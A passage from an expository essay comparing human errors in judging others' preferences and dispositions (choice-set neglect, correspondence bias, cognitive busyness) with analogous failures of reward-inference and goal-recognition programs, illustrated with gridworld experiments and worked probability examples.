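People can make a related mistake when they can see the options. Hu, Moon and VanEpps (2026), in *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others’ Preferences*, ran six preregistered experiments with 10,092 American adults. According to Chicago Booth, Hu's business school, participants in the first experiment read about ordering a side dish from a restaurant menu that listed either two or six. Some picked a dish and rated how much they liked it. Others saw someone else's pick and predicted how much that person would like it.

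People should like their choice more when it comes from a longer menu. If someone's liking for different dishes follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the better of two random dishes scores 0.56 on average and the best of six scores 1.27. Participants who chose for themselves did like their choice more when it came from the longer menu, but those who judged somebody else's choice underestimated this effect. Misbach (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Choice Context Matters*, a summary from Vanderbilt University, reporting that these observers treated a choice from two options much like a choice from six.

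The error shrank when participants considered several menu sizes at once, or when the experimenters reminded them of the menu size before they made their prediction. It also shrank when the experimenters described the decision as a ranking. Hu and colleagues conclude that people understand why menu size matters but usually don't think of it.

A program that uses the choice formula has the opposite weakness. The formula's denominator includes every option on the menu, so the program automatically gives a choice from two options less weight than a choice from six. But it can't detect that its menu is wrong.

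### Robots with the wrong choice set

Some methods avoid this difficulty. When a robot shows someone two routes and asks which is better, the options are known because the robot supplied them. But a robot that watches someone demonstrate a route sees only that route and has to assume what else the person could have done. Freedman and colleagues studied what happens when that assumption is false, which they call choice set misspecification. Their result is an early one from a workshop paper, and the settings were deliberately simple.

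"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" classifies the ways a robot can be wrong about a person's options by two criteria. The first is whether the robot leaves out real options, adds imaginary ones, or does both. The second is whether the best option across both sets, judged by what the person truly wants, was available to the person (the A classes) or only imagined by the robot (the B classes). This gives five classes rather than six, because a robot that adds no imaginary options can't have imagined the best one.

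Freedman and colleagues left out cases in which the person does something the robot had thought impossible. In those cases the robot knows that its assumptions are wrong and can fall back on safe behaviour. Cases in which everything the person does looks normal to the robot are the worrying ones.

The experiments used four gridworlds, which are simple simulated maps of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in the top left corner and can move one square at a time in any direction, including diagonally. The goal is in the bottom right corner, and some squares contain lava. The reward function has a weight for lava, a weight for each time step and a fixed bonus for reaching the goal. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or after 35 steps. The robot knows the bonus but has to work out the two weights from a single demonstration.

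For each map, Freedman and colleagues collected every route that would be best under at least one possible reward function. From these routes they drew random pairs of choice sets, one for the simulated person and one for the robot to assume. They drew six pairs per class on each map, which gave 24 cases per class. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration available. The robot then interpreted it twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with the wrong one, and planned a route from each interpretation.

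Regret is the difference in true reward between those two routes. It measures only the harm done by the wrong choice set, since even a robot with the right set might learn the wrong weights from one demonstration. It can be negative when a wrong assumption happens to push the robot towards the truth.

| Class | Options the robot assumes | Could the person have chosen the best option? | Mean regret |
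|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some real ones missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones plus imaginary ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some real ones missing, some imaginary ones added | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones plus imaginary ones | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some real ones missing, some imaginary ones added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set usually made no difference to the quality of the robot's route. The danger comes from rare, severe failures, nearly all in B3. The worst B3 case had a regret of 24.7, compared with a maximum of 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. B3 had only 24 cases, so that one failure accounts for about half of its mean regret of 2.059. The mean is therefore a poor estimate of the average harm to expect, but the experiment does show that failures in B3 can be far worse than in the other classes.

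Wrong choice sets also affected the robot's confidence. It tended to be overconfident in A1 and A3 and underconfident in A2 and B2. The peanut shopper belongs to B2 if she likes the contents, yet the observer in that example became overconfident. Because she had only one option, the observer should have learned nothing from her purchase, and any confidence it gained was unjustified.

### How an observer infers the opposite

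B3 is so much worse than B2 because of what the robot leaves out. Suppose our shopper now sees two packs of peanuts with freshness scores of 0 and 1, and misses a third with a score of 3. She takes the fresher of the two she can see. The observer wants to know whether she prefers fresh peanuts, so that reward equals freshness, or stale ones, so that reward equals minus freshness. With β at 1 and even priors, her choice leads to very different conclusions depending on the assumed options:

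| Freshness of the packs the observer assumes she saw | Probability that she prefers fresh peanuts |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (correct) | 73% |
| 0, 1 and 3 | 31% |
| 1 and 3 | 12% |

In the second row, adding the pack she missed already misleads the observer, because she seems to have turned down much better peanuts. But the observer can still see that she also turned down something worse. In the third row the observer can't see that, so her choice is the worst of the assumed options, and the natural conclusion is that she was looking for bad peanuts.

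Freedman and colleagues show the same thing in a gridworld. The simulated person wanted a short route with little lava, but both available routes were poor, and the person demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. A robot with a B2 choice set correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but wrongly inferred that they liked long routes, because its set included shorter routes with just as much lava. A robot with a B3 choice set, in which the demonstrated route was the longest and had the most lava, wrongly inferred that the person wanted a long route with a lot of lava.

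They argue that if the person has at least two options, this complete reversal can happen only in B3. In B2 the robot knows every option the person had, including whatever the person rejected as worse. The original shopper doesn't meet this condition because she saw only one pack. She rejected nothing, so her pack can be the worst one in the observer's set.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that randomly chosen sets are not very realistic, so they also ran one case based on a plausible human habit. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, and considered only routes that ended there. For the robot, the goal was just one feature of the map. The best demonstration would have avoided the lava without reaching the goal, but the person never considered it and gave a long route through lava instead. The robot treated the better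 route as one that the person had rejected, and the regret was 0.666. This is only one constructed case, but the error arose from a difference in how an ordinary word was read, without any strange behaviour from the person.

### When the errors cancel

Freedman and colleagues also prove that assuming the wrong choice set does no harm on average if two conditions hold. The person must make the same choice from either set, and the robot must be as likely to assume set Y when the person has set X as to assume X when the person has Y.

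In the proof, the person's choice is fixed, and V(X) is the true reward the robot earns after treating that choice as one from X. If the person had X but the robot assumes Y, the regret is V(X) − V(Y). If the sets are swapped, the regret is V(Y) − V(X). The two cases are equally likely, so the average regret is zero. The figures for A1 and A2 are exact opposites because swapping the two choice sets in any A1 case produces an A2 case.

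It is a neat result, but I would not expect it to offer much protection in practice.

The peanut shopper doesn't meet the first condition if she likes the contents, because she would have bought the plain pack if she had noticed it. The invisibility problem also makes the symmetry doubtful, since an observer who can't see constraints will tend to imagine unavailable options more often than overlook available ones.

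### Too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set, because this makes the slightly helpful A2 cases more likely and the dangerous B3 cases less likely. The drawback is that a larger set also makes B2 cases more likely, and the shopper who likes contents is one of these.

*I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends the reverse when people steer a robot arm or similar machine by remote control. Many robots treat the user as able to give any demonstration, even though the user may have limited control over the machine. The proposed method starts with a choice set of only the demonstrations the user gave. It then adds routes the user would have produced with small random changes to the inputs, and simpler routes that keep the inputs roughly constant. The aim is to compare each demonstration only with things the user could surely have done.

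If the method succeeds in this, it rules out B2 and B3 entirely, because both require an imaginary option that beats all the real ones. But it also gives up information. In the extreme case, where the choice set contains only the observed demonstration, the top and bottom of the formula are equal and the robot learns nothing, which happens to be right for a shopper who saw only one pack. When people's options are hard to check, it seems safer to underestimate them, because a robot that learns slowly is easier to correct than one that is confidently wrong.

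Economists have worked on this problem for longer, since sales records show what people bought but seldom what they looked at. Their work applies here because a standard economic model of choice uses the same choice rule as a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) notes that Manski built unobserved choice sets into a general model of choice in 1977.

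One approach, which Abaluck and Adams-Prassl published in 2021, looks for overlooked options by examining how demand responds to features such as price. If shoppers consider every pack, a small price rise on the plain pack should affect demand for the flashy one as much as the same rise on the flashy pack affects demand for the plain one. Unequal effects suggest that prices are changing which packs people consider. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* shows that equal effects don't prove that people consider every pack, because they also occur when people overlook the same options whatever the price. Our shopper never sees the plain pack, so neither price makes her switch, and the test would miss what she overlooked.

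Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, proposes treating the options a person has chosen in the past as the options that person considers. He proves that with enough data this gives correct estimates if people follow the noisily rational formula and their choice probabilities stay the same from one occasion to the next. The shopper has only ever bought the flashy pack, so her choice set would contain only that pack, and the observer would rightly learn nothing from her ten purchases. The method fails for Anna, who has chosen both tea and coffee, because it would count coffee as an option on the nine mornings when the tin was empty. Her case violates Guevara's condition of stable probabilities, because her probability of making tea was 1 on each of those mornings and lower on the tenth.

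Another correction gives more weight to comparisons that rarely appear in the data. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, warn that ignoring which items people encountered confuses exposure with taste. Their method estimates the probability that a shopper encounters each item, multiplies the two probabilities for each pair, and weights the comparison by the inverse of the product. If 80% of shoppers encounter one wine and 10% encounter another, the product is 8%, and each comparison of the two gets a weight of 12.5.

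On data from an online wine retailer, the method recommended wines better than a popularity-based benchmark, especially wines customers had not bought before. But Chen and colleagues assume that a customer who bought one category of wine and not another prefers the first. A customer who never saw the second category still counts as having rejected it, and the weighting can give that false rejection more influence. The method handles comparisons missing from the data better than comparisons the customer never made.

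*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without writing down a model of choice. The training data is behaviour on tasks where the designers already know the reward. A program trained on enough shoppers who overlook things could learn that a purchase is weaker evidence than it looks, but only if the training examples contain the same kinds of oversight as the behaviour it later interprets.

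### A road that is shut

A goal recogniser also has a choice set, made up of the plans the program treats as open to the actor. If the set omits a plan the actor could follow, or includes one the actor could not, the program can infer the wrong destination.

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), do without a plan library. Their program has a model of the world and uses planning software to work out the cheapest plan for each possible goal. For every goal G it calculates two costs: the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

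P(O | G) = 1 / [1 + exp(β × Δ)]

Actions that take someone on a detour from a goal make Δ positive for that goal and count against it. Bayes' rule then turns the Δ values into a probability for each goal.

A driver leaves home for either the hospital or the stadium. High Street leads straight to the hospital, 4 km away. The ring road reaches a junction after 3 km, and from there the hospital and the stadium are each another 3 km. An 8 km country lane also leads from home to the stadium. The driver is going to the hospital but takes the ring road because High Street is shut. The program has tracked the car as far as the junction and has no information about the closure.

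| Destination | Shortest route by the ring road | Shortest route avoiding it | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, if High Street is open | 6 km | 4 km | 2 |
| Hospital, if High Street is shut | 6 km | 14 km | −8 |
| Stadium | 6 km | 8 km | −2 |

With β at 1 and even priors, the program assigns the stadium a probability of 88%. This matches the shopper's figure because the error is the same. The program treats the driver as having rejected a shorter route to the hospital, when no such route was open. With the correct map, it would have slightly favored the hospital, at 53%.

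An earlier version of the method, from 2009, would have done worse. It kept only goals for which the observed actions fitted an optimal plan, so it would have ruled out the hospital altogether.

Unlike the shopper's taste, the driver's destination soon becomes clear. Two kilometres past the junction on the hospital road, the program gives the hospital a probability of 87%, even with the wrong map, because the driver would now have to turn back to reach the stadium. The error still matters if someone has to act early, for example to clear a parking space or stop a suspect. It also persists if the program never sees the rest of the journey. The program would compute odds of e²⁰ to 1 for the stadium if it had only camera footage of the same driver joining the ring road on ten mornings and assumed one regular destination.

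Ramírez and Geffner explicitly assume that the actor and the observer both have complete information about the initial state of the world, which here includes whether High Street is open. That assumption fails here, but it held in their tests. When the program used an optimal planner and was given half of an actor's actions, the true goal was among its top-ranked answers in every problem across six domains. That is an impressive result, but it doesn't show how the program performs when its information omits a road closure.

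A plan library fails more abruptly. Suppose the library lists High Street as the only way to the hospital, and the ring road and the lane as ways to the stadium. Once the driver joins the ring road, only the stadium has a matching plan. When the driver later turns towards the hospital, nothing in the library matches. This mismatch is at least a warning, much like the impossible choices that Freedman and colleagues set aside. Ramírez and Geffner's program produces no such clear signal, because it can score any detour and always ranks one goal above another or rates them equal.

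Adding the detour to the library would fix this example, but designers can't list every detour in advance. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, observe that the number of routes across a city or a sea is potentially infinite, which is one reason researchers turned to programs that generate plans as needed. Their method ranks destinations using only the starting point and the current location. For known entrances and destinations, it can calculate the probabilities before anyone arrives. That makes it fast, but the stored probabilities become outdated if the map changes, for example when an airport closes a corridor.

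Newer recognisers still make similar assumptions. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) lets the observer act to gather information, but gives it the actor's true environment dynamics (which actions are possible and what they lead to). In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) train a program on recorded journeys, including those of pedestrians at intersections and vehicles at roundabouts. The program learns how people typically move towards each destination, and is good at considering several destinations while the path fits them all. But Anschel and Keren assume that obstacles and passages stay fixed while the program is watching, and that it is used in the environment where it was trained. The program would learn from journeys recorded while High Street was open that drivers bound for the hospital seldom use the ring road.

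A person who knows about the closure might catch the mistake if the program gave its reasons. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) develops explanations that pick out the observation with the most influence on the program's answer. Here that would be the turn onto the ring road, and anyone who had seen the barriers on High Street could discount it. But the explanations also increased users' trust, which would be unhelpful for users who knew no more about the closure than the program did.

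Two other works let the program allow for gaps in its own model. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) and the thesis *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) assume that the actor plans with a complete model of the world while the observer's model is incomplete. Designers mark some conditions and effects of actions as merely possible. For example, they could note that driving down High Street may require a permit or an open barrier, so the program would no longer assume that the route is available. This works only for gaps that the designers suspect, so if nobody marks High Street as a road that might close, the program will treat it as open.

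## Errors made when the situation is known

An observer who hears the museum guide's plea, or who knows that a teacher chose the side of an essay, can still misjudge the actor. The observer may be wrong about how strongly people respond to the pressure, and knowing about the pressure may also bias how the observer perceives the actor's behaviour. Even an observer who avoids both errors may not fully correct for the pressure. Psychologists have found all three errors in people. Programs can make comparable errors, though the parallel is closest for misjudging how strongly people respond to pressure.

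### How strongly people expect pressure to work

In 1980 Steven Sherman had interviewers ask female students to write an essay in favour of banning visitors of the opposite sex from student dormitories, whatever they thought of the idea. One group first predicted whether they would agree to such a request, and 29% said they would. A second group heard only that a request might come, and 67% of them wrote the essay when it came two weeks later. These figures are from 山口 (Yamaguchi, 2007), *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生*, a Japanese paper on how stating an intention changes later behaviour.

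Walker and colleagues rightly use this study to show that not everyone complies with a request, since a third of the second group refused. But the students expected the request to have much less effect than it did. The groups were small (17 and 21 students), though the gap between them was large.

An observer who shares the students' expectations will overestimate how much the essay reveals about its writer's attitude. The museum equation can give the size of this error if *d* now stands for support for the ban and *s* is set to produce each rate of compliance. The estimates below are in standard deviations from the average student's attitude.

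| Compliance the observer expects | Estimate for a student who writes the essay | Estimate for a student who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (correct) | 0.28 | −0.56 |
| 29% | 0.60 | −0.25 |

The mistaken observer infers about twice as much support for the ban among people who write the essay as the evidence warrants, and learns less than half of what they should from a refusal.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, an experimenter told volunteers to give a "learner", who was really an accomplice, stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. According to Skeptic magazine, the 40 psychiatrists Milgram consulted beforehand predicted that 1% of volunteers would continue to the last switch, at 450 volts. In fact, 65% did. In 1979, Günter Bierbrauer examined how observers judge the people in this study. According to Gilbert and Malone, observers expected too much defiance and therefore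 drew unwarranted conclusions about the character of those who obeyed.

Refusing was fairly unusual, so the volunteers who did it were probably more independent than most. But an observer who underestimates the pressure will expect nearly everyone to refuse, and will think these volunteers only did what anyone would do. The same observer will see the ordinary people who complied as cruel.

Observers may show correspondence bias even after being told about the pressure on the person they are judging. Scopelliti, Min and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias*, describe a 1974 experiment by Miller and colleagues in which participants had just read about the power of situations. The participants still attributed undesirable traits to people who obeyed Milgram's instructions to the end. Some inference of this kind is legitimate because a third of volunteers refuse.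 The result is therefore evidence of bias only if the participants inferred more than that refusal rate supports.

People can also overestimate how much a situation will influence behavior. In another of Sherman's experiments, callers phoned people picked from a telephone directory about spending three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Of those asked to predict whether they would agree to do it, 48% said they would. In a separate group who were simply asked to do it, 4% agreed. Yamaguchi points out that volunteering is socially desirable and writing an essay against one's own opinion isn't, so people may have predicted whatever made them look good. If so, Sherman's results are partly about self-image and are weaker evidence of what people believe about situations in general.

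Gilbert and Malone cite other cases in which people overestimated a situation's power. In a 1958 study by Strickland, participants attributed an employee's honest work too much to a supervisor's watchfulness and too little to the employee's own honesty. Gilbert and Malone add that social psychologists deliberately study situations whose power surprises people, so their experiments can't show how often people underestimate situations elsewhere.

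When interviewers in Sherman's study later made the essay request to the 15 students who had predicted their own behaviour, only 33% complied, and 14 of the 15 did exactly what they had predicted. Making the prediction had changed the behaviour, and Sherman called such errors self-erasing. If he had compared each student's prediction only with that student's own behaviour, the predictions would have looked very accurate.

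### Judging others by one's own choice

One source of an observer's expectations is the observer's own response. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, report four studies in which people thought their own responses were relatively common. They also thought that different responses revealed more about the personalities of those who gave them.

In the best-known study, students were asked to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Eat at Joe's". According to Changing Minds, a website about persuasion, those who agreed thought that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused thought that 67% would refuse. The two groups therefore disagreed about how strong the request was. If both saw a third student wearing the sign, the refusers would have more reason, given their estimate, to think that student peculiar.

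It is less clear that the estimates themselves were unreasonable, because a person's own choice is evidence about what people do. Suppose someone starts by treating every compliance rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing one person comply, they should estimate the rate at two thirds, or at one third if that person refuses. The students' estimates were close to these values, so they might have been reasoning well from a sample of one. The estimates in later experiments are harder to excuse, because participants still relied on their own responses when they also had statistics about other people.

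### Programs that expect the wrong behaviour

A program that infers rewards predicts behavior using a model of how people act on what they want. If the model underestimates the effect of a situational pressure, the program attributes the difference between predicted and actual behavior to the person.

Suppose a visitor of exactly average generosity returns to the museum many times, always to a pleading guide, so that *s* is 3. The visitor gives on 95% of visits. A program that sets *s* at 2 can match this rate only by setting the visitor's generosity at 1, so it counts each unit of pressure it misses as a unit of generosity. After one donation, the same mistake raised the estimate only from 0.06 to 0.14, because the prior held it near the average. Over many visits, the data outweigh the prior and the estimate approaches 1.

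This is a good counterpart to Bierbrauer's finding. The main difference is that people seem to base their expectations on their own reactions, while a program bases them on whatever its designers wrote down or its training data contained.

Designers also have to choose a value for β, which measures a person's consistency. Suppose the peanut shopper did see both packs when she bought the flashy one. The probability that she likes packaging is then 73% with β at 0.5, 88% with β at 1, and 98% with β at 2. If designers set β too high, the program will mistake a careless purchase for a firm preference.

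*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test of what happens when a program misjudges how consistent a demonstrator is. The simulated demonstrators had four levels of consistency (β), from random to optimal, and the program interpreted each of them using all four values of β. The experiment covered 30 random seeds and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. Slightly underestimating consistency was generally safer than overestimating it, and when there were few demonstrations, the program did best with a β below the true value. The score compared the probabilities that the program and the demonstrator gave to the best action, so it doesn't directly measure errors in the inferred rewards. The result still supports some caution about treating people as precise optimisers.

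Getting the rationality parameter β wrong is only loosely like misjudging the pressure on a person. Lowering β makes all of the person's choices more random, whereas an order pushes them towards one option. A reader who knows that a student was ordered to support legalising marijuana can conclude from a weak essay that the student opposes it. A program that only lowered β for ordered essays would give the essay less weight, but could never conclude from it that the student opposes legalisation.

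The same limit applies to a recent proposal for training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model, and a program infers a reward function from their preferences. RLHF usually uses one β for all comparisons, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with how reliable each comparison is likely to be. Discounting less reliable comparisons is sensible if the bias could go either way. But if people consistently prefer longer answers, giving their judgments less weight won't remove the preference for length.

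Other mistakes come from assuming the wrong kind of reasoner. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared programs given a simulated person's type of irrationality with programs that always assumed noisily rational choice. Using the wrong model impaired the inference far more than the irrationalities themselves did. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead goes to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off. A program that assumes the person considered both will infer that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

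People who are still learning pose a similar problem. Someone may make tea for a week only because they haven't worked out the new coffee machine. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that noisily rational choice doesn't describe learning, since its errors needn't shrink with experience. It therefore pairs the choice rule with the learner's own estimate of the rewards, which may start out wrong. The total error in that estimate must grow more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error falls towards zero. Under this model, later choices are better evidence than early ones.

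### How far a small modelling error can spread

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a discouraging and an encouraging answer.

A discouraging proof shows that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and the real behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof depends on altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues reasonably consider unlikely in practice.

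The encouraging answer is an upper limit on the average error. Let θ* be the numbers that define the true reward, θ̃ the program's estimate of them, π* the person's real behaviour and π̃ the behaviour the program assumes. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(π* ‖ π̃)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Hong and colleagues define it at the true reward and average it over the circumstances the person meets. The program can't calculate this limit because it has no access to the true reward or the person's real behaviour. The constant *c* describes how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. As the model of the person improves, D falls and so does the limit on the error.

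The theorem requires *c* to be above zero. When Anna has only tea, she makes tea whatever she prefers, so *c* is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Strong pressure also weakens the guarantee. If generosity at the museum can range from −1 to 1, *c* is about 0.20 when there is no pressure and 0.018 when the guide pleads, so the same divergence allows a squared error about eleven times as large when the guide pleads. The guarantee is therefore weakest for heavily constrained behaviour, which is also where people show correspondence bias.

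Hong and colleagues simulated people acting in gridworlds and playing Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, some were short-sighted, and others were still learning the game. In each case, smaller errors in the model of the person went with smaller errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. The program had to infer where the pad was, so if it assumed competent flying, it risked treating the players' failures as their aim. The researchers trained another program to imitate the players, then gradually shifted the assumed behaviour from near-perfect flying towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as they did so.

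These results are compatible with the damage Chan and colleagues found. A small error in the model may well be harmless, but the usual assumption that people are noisily rational can be far from how a particular person behaves.

### Seeing what the situation suggests

Knowing the situation can also change what an observer thinks the actor did. Yaacov Trope proposed in 1986 that observers first identify an act and then work out what caused it. If the act is ambiguous, they use the situation to identify it. A person's tears look sadder at a funeral than at a birthday party. When observers later subtract the effect of the situation, they start from an impression of the act that the situation has already exaggerated.

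Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel had tested something like this in 1976, with a silent film of a young woman being interviewed. They told some participants that she was talking about sex and others that she was talking about politics. Some learned the topic before watching, and others only afterwards.

According to Gilbert and Malone, participants who learned the topic afterwards thought the woman was a less anxious person if the topic was sex, presumably because that topic would make many people nervous. But those who knew the topic beforehand thought she was a more anxious person if it was sex. On Trope's account, they expected her to be nervous, saw more nervousness than she showed, and then discounted only as much as the topic explained.

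Scopelliti and colleagues summarise the film study differently, writing that participants found the woman about equally anxious whichever topic they had in mind. Their summary doesn't separate those who learned the topic before the film from those who learned it afterwards, so opposite effects in the two groups could roughly cancel out. In 1988 and 1989, Trope and his co-workers found similar effects of knowing the situation, so the film study isn't the only evidence for the idea.

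A small example shows how the reversal can happen even when each step looks sensible. Suppose that half of women are nervous people and half are calm people. These are the chances that each will act anxiously:

| | Talking about sex | Talking about politics |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous person | 90% | 40% |
| Calm person | 60% | 10% |

The film is unclear. What it shows is 1.5 times as likely if the woman is acting anxiously as if she is not. An observer who doesn't know the topic gives a 60% chance that she is acting anxiously, settles on that reading, and only then learns what she was discussing. Someone who knows the topic from the start will settle on "anxious" for sex but "relaxed" for politics, since few people are anxious when they talk about politics. A careful observer never settles on either reading and keeps both possibilities open. They reach these probabilities that she is a nervous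 person:

| Observer | Topic is sex | Topic is politics |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the topic afterwards | 60% | 80% |
| Knows the topic beforehand | 60% | 40% |
| Keeps both readings open | 53% | 53% |

The first two rows reproduce the reversal. The third shows that the film was too unclear to support a strong conclusion for either topic. Viewers could reasonably use the topic to interpret the film, but they were wrong to then treat their interpretation as though the film had established it.

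Context has little effect on how observers perceive an unmistakable act, since few people would confuse a punch with a kiss. If an act is very different from what observers expect, they may exaggerate the difference. Gilbert and Malone imagine a Baptist congregation that expects a sermon on Christian morals and hears a lecture on the health benefits of bisexuality. The listeners might well remember the lecture as more liberal than it was.

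### Counting the context twice

A program could make Trope's error if one part of it identifies acts and another infers goals or traits. Suppose a perception module processes the interview film and uses the topic to help identify the behaviour. When the topic is sex, it reports odds of 4.5 to 1 that the woman is acting anxiously. The film contributes a factor of 1.5 to these odds, and the topic contributes a factor of 3. If a reasoning module treats the full 4.5 as evidence from the film and then applies its own information about the topic, it counts the topic twice. The program then gives a 57% chance that she is a nervous person if the topic is sex and 46% if it is politics. The correct figure is 53% for both.

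The remedy is simple in principle. The perception module can report only the evidence from the film and leave the topic to the reasoning module. Or it can use the topic itself and report the probability of each reading, as long as the reasoning module doesn't factor in the topic again. Neither remedy works if the perception module reports only its best guess.

This counterpart is a prediction from how such a system would work, and no measured case supports it. The structural match is close, but it doesn't show how often real systems make the mistake. A program that infers goals directly from video, without separate modules, may have no identifiable step where the double counting happens.

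### Remembering the situation without using it

An observer may know the situation, judge its force correctly and see the act clearly, yet still fail to combine this information when judging the actor. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, tested the idea that observers need little effort to infer a disposition that matches the act, but more effort to correct that inference.

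Forty-seven female students watched seven silent clips of a woman talking with a stranger, and in five of them she looked anxious. Subtitles gave the topic of each clip. For half the students, the five anxious clips had topics such as sexual fantasies, public humiliation and personal failures. For the other half, every topic was mundane, such as world travel or great books. The students then rated how anxious the woman was in everyday life, on scales from 1 to 13.

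Half the students also had to memorise the topics in order, and this choice of distraction was important. An ordinary distraction, such as counting flashes of light, might have stopped them from noticing the topics. Memorising the topics also took attention, but it ensured that these students had the information they needed for the correction.

| Topics in the anxious clips | Students who only judged | Students who also memorised the topics |
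|---|---|---|
| Mundane | 10.31 | 9.28 |
| Embarrassing | 7.79 | 8.88 |
| Difference | 2.52 | 0.40 |

Students who only had to judge the woman took the topics into account. They thought she was much more anxious by nature if she had fidgeted while discussing books than if she had fidgeted while discussing her fantasies. The students who memorised the topics judged her almost equally anxious in both cases, although they remembered the topics better, scoring 11.79 out of 14 on recall against 10.30. The same pattern appeared when the students predicted how anxious she would be in new situations, such as a job interview.

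Among the busy students, those who remembered the embarrassing topics best rated the woman as most anxious, while those who remembered the mundane topics best rated her as least anxious. This is the expected pattern if memorising used up the attention needed for the correction. These correlations come from groups of only 11 and 13 students, and the main difference between the busy and attentive groups only just reached statistical significance (p = .05).

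Walker and colleagues left distraction experiments out of their model. This experiment is hard to fit into the model because the busy students can't simply have missed the topics. They remembered the topics better than the other students did but used them less.

The results also show that an unfinished correction differs from correspondence bias. When the topics were mundane, the busy students rated the woman as less anxious than the attentive ones did, because they had not treated the mundane topics as a reason to infer a stronger disposition. People who ignore the situation exaggerate dispositions only when the situation encourages the act.

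In a second experiment, students listened to a man read a speech for or against legal abortion, knowing that the experimenter had assigned his side. Some also knew that they would soon have to write and read a speech on an assigned topic themselves. These students made less allowance for the assignment than those who only had to listen, even though they would soon be in his position. Their estimates of the speaker's attitude differed by 6.4 points between the two speeches on a 13-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for the other students. Both groups remembered equally well which side he had been given.

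Gilbert and colleagues' experiment shows that distraction can roughly double the effect of an assigned speech. It can't show whether the distracted listeners discounted the assignment a little or ignored it completely, because it didn't include a speaker who had chosen his side. The researchers also excluded 16 of the 63 students for doubting that the speaker was real.

They also suggest that ordinary correspondence bias comes from ordinary distraction. Even a student with nothing else to do in a laboratory may be thinking about an uncomfortable chair or tomorrow's chemistry exam. The suggestion is plausible but speculative, and they acknowledge that limited mental resources are only one way to interpret their data.

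Later work offers some support for the role of effort. Scopelliti and colleagues cite findings that people who enjoy analytical thinking are less prone to the bias and people who want quick answers are more prone. In their own research, making information about the situation easier to process helped those most prone to the bias. This result doesn't isolate the correction step, because the easier information might also have helped people notice the situation or grasp how strongly it affected behavior.

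### Asking about the situation first

In 1993 Douglas Krull found that what observers infer first depends on what they want to know. If they always began with the actor's disposition, distraction would always lead them to credit the actor too much or too little, given the situation. As Gilbert and Malone describe the work, observers who wanted to understand the situation first inferred something about it. Seeing an anxious woman, they concluded that she must be discussing a difficult topic, then corrected for the possibility that she was simply an anxious person.

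Distraction disrupted this correction as well, but it produced the opposite error. Busy observers attributed too much of the woman's behavior to the situation because they failed to allow for her disposition. Both cases support the part of the account that says people first judge whatever they are asking about, whether the actor or the situation, and then need effort to correct that judgment. People commonly start with the actor, perhaps because they so often want to know about the actor.

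### When a calculation stops too soon

Programs often work toward a difficult answer in steps and may stop before reaching it. Whether this resembles human correspondence bias depends on where the program starts.

For the visitor who gives money after the guide's plea, an estimate that ignores the plea puts generosity at 0.41, and the correct estimate is 0.06. A program that starts at 0.41 and stops halfway through its correction would answer 0.24, which looks like the human error. But a program that starts from the average visitor, at 0, and stops halfway would answer 0.03, inferring too little generosity. Many programs include the known constraint in the calculation from the beginning, so they have no separate correction to leave unfinished.

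*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides evidence of a related problem. It compares its method with an older one, AVRIL, and both with a slow method that samples from the correct distribution of possible rewards. The test used 100 random gridworlds with five short demonstrations in each. Each method produced a range that should have contained the true reward 90% of the time.

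| Method | How often the range contained the true reward | Score of the resulting behaviour (random = 0, optimal = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling method | 89% | 75 |
| New method | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

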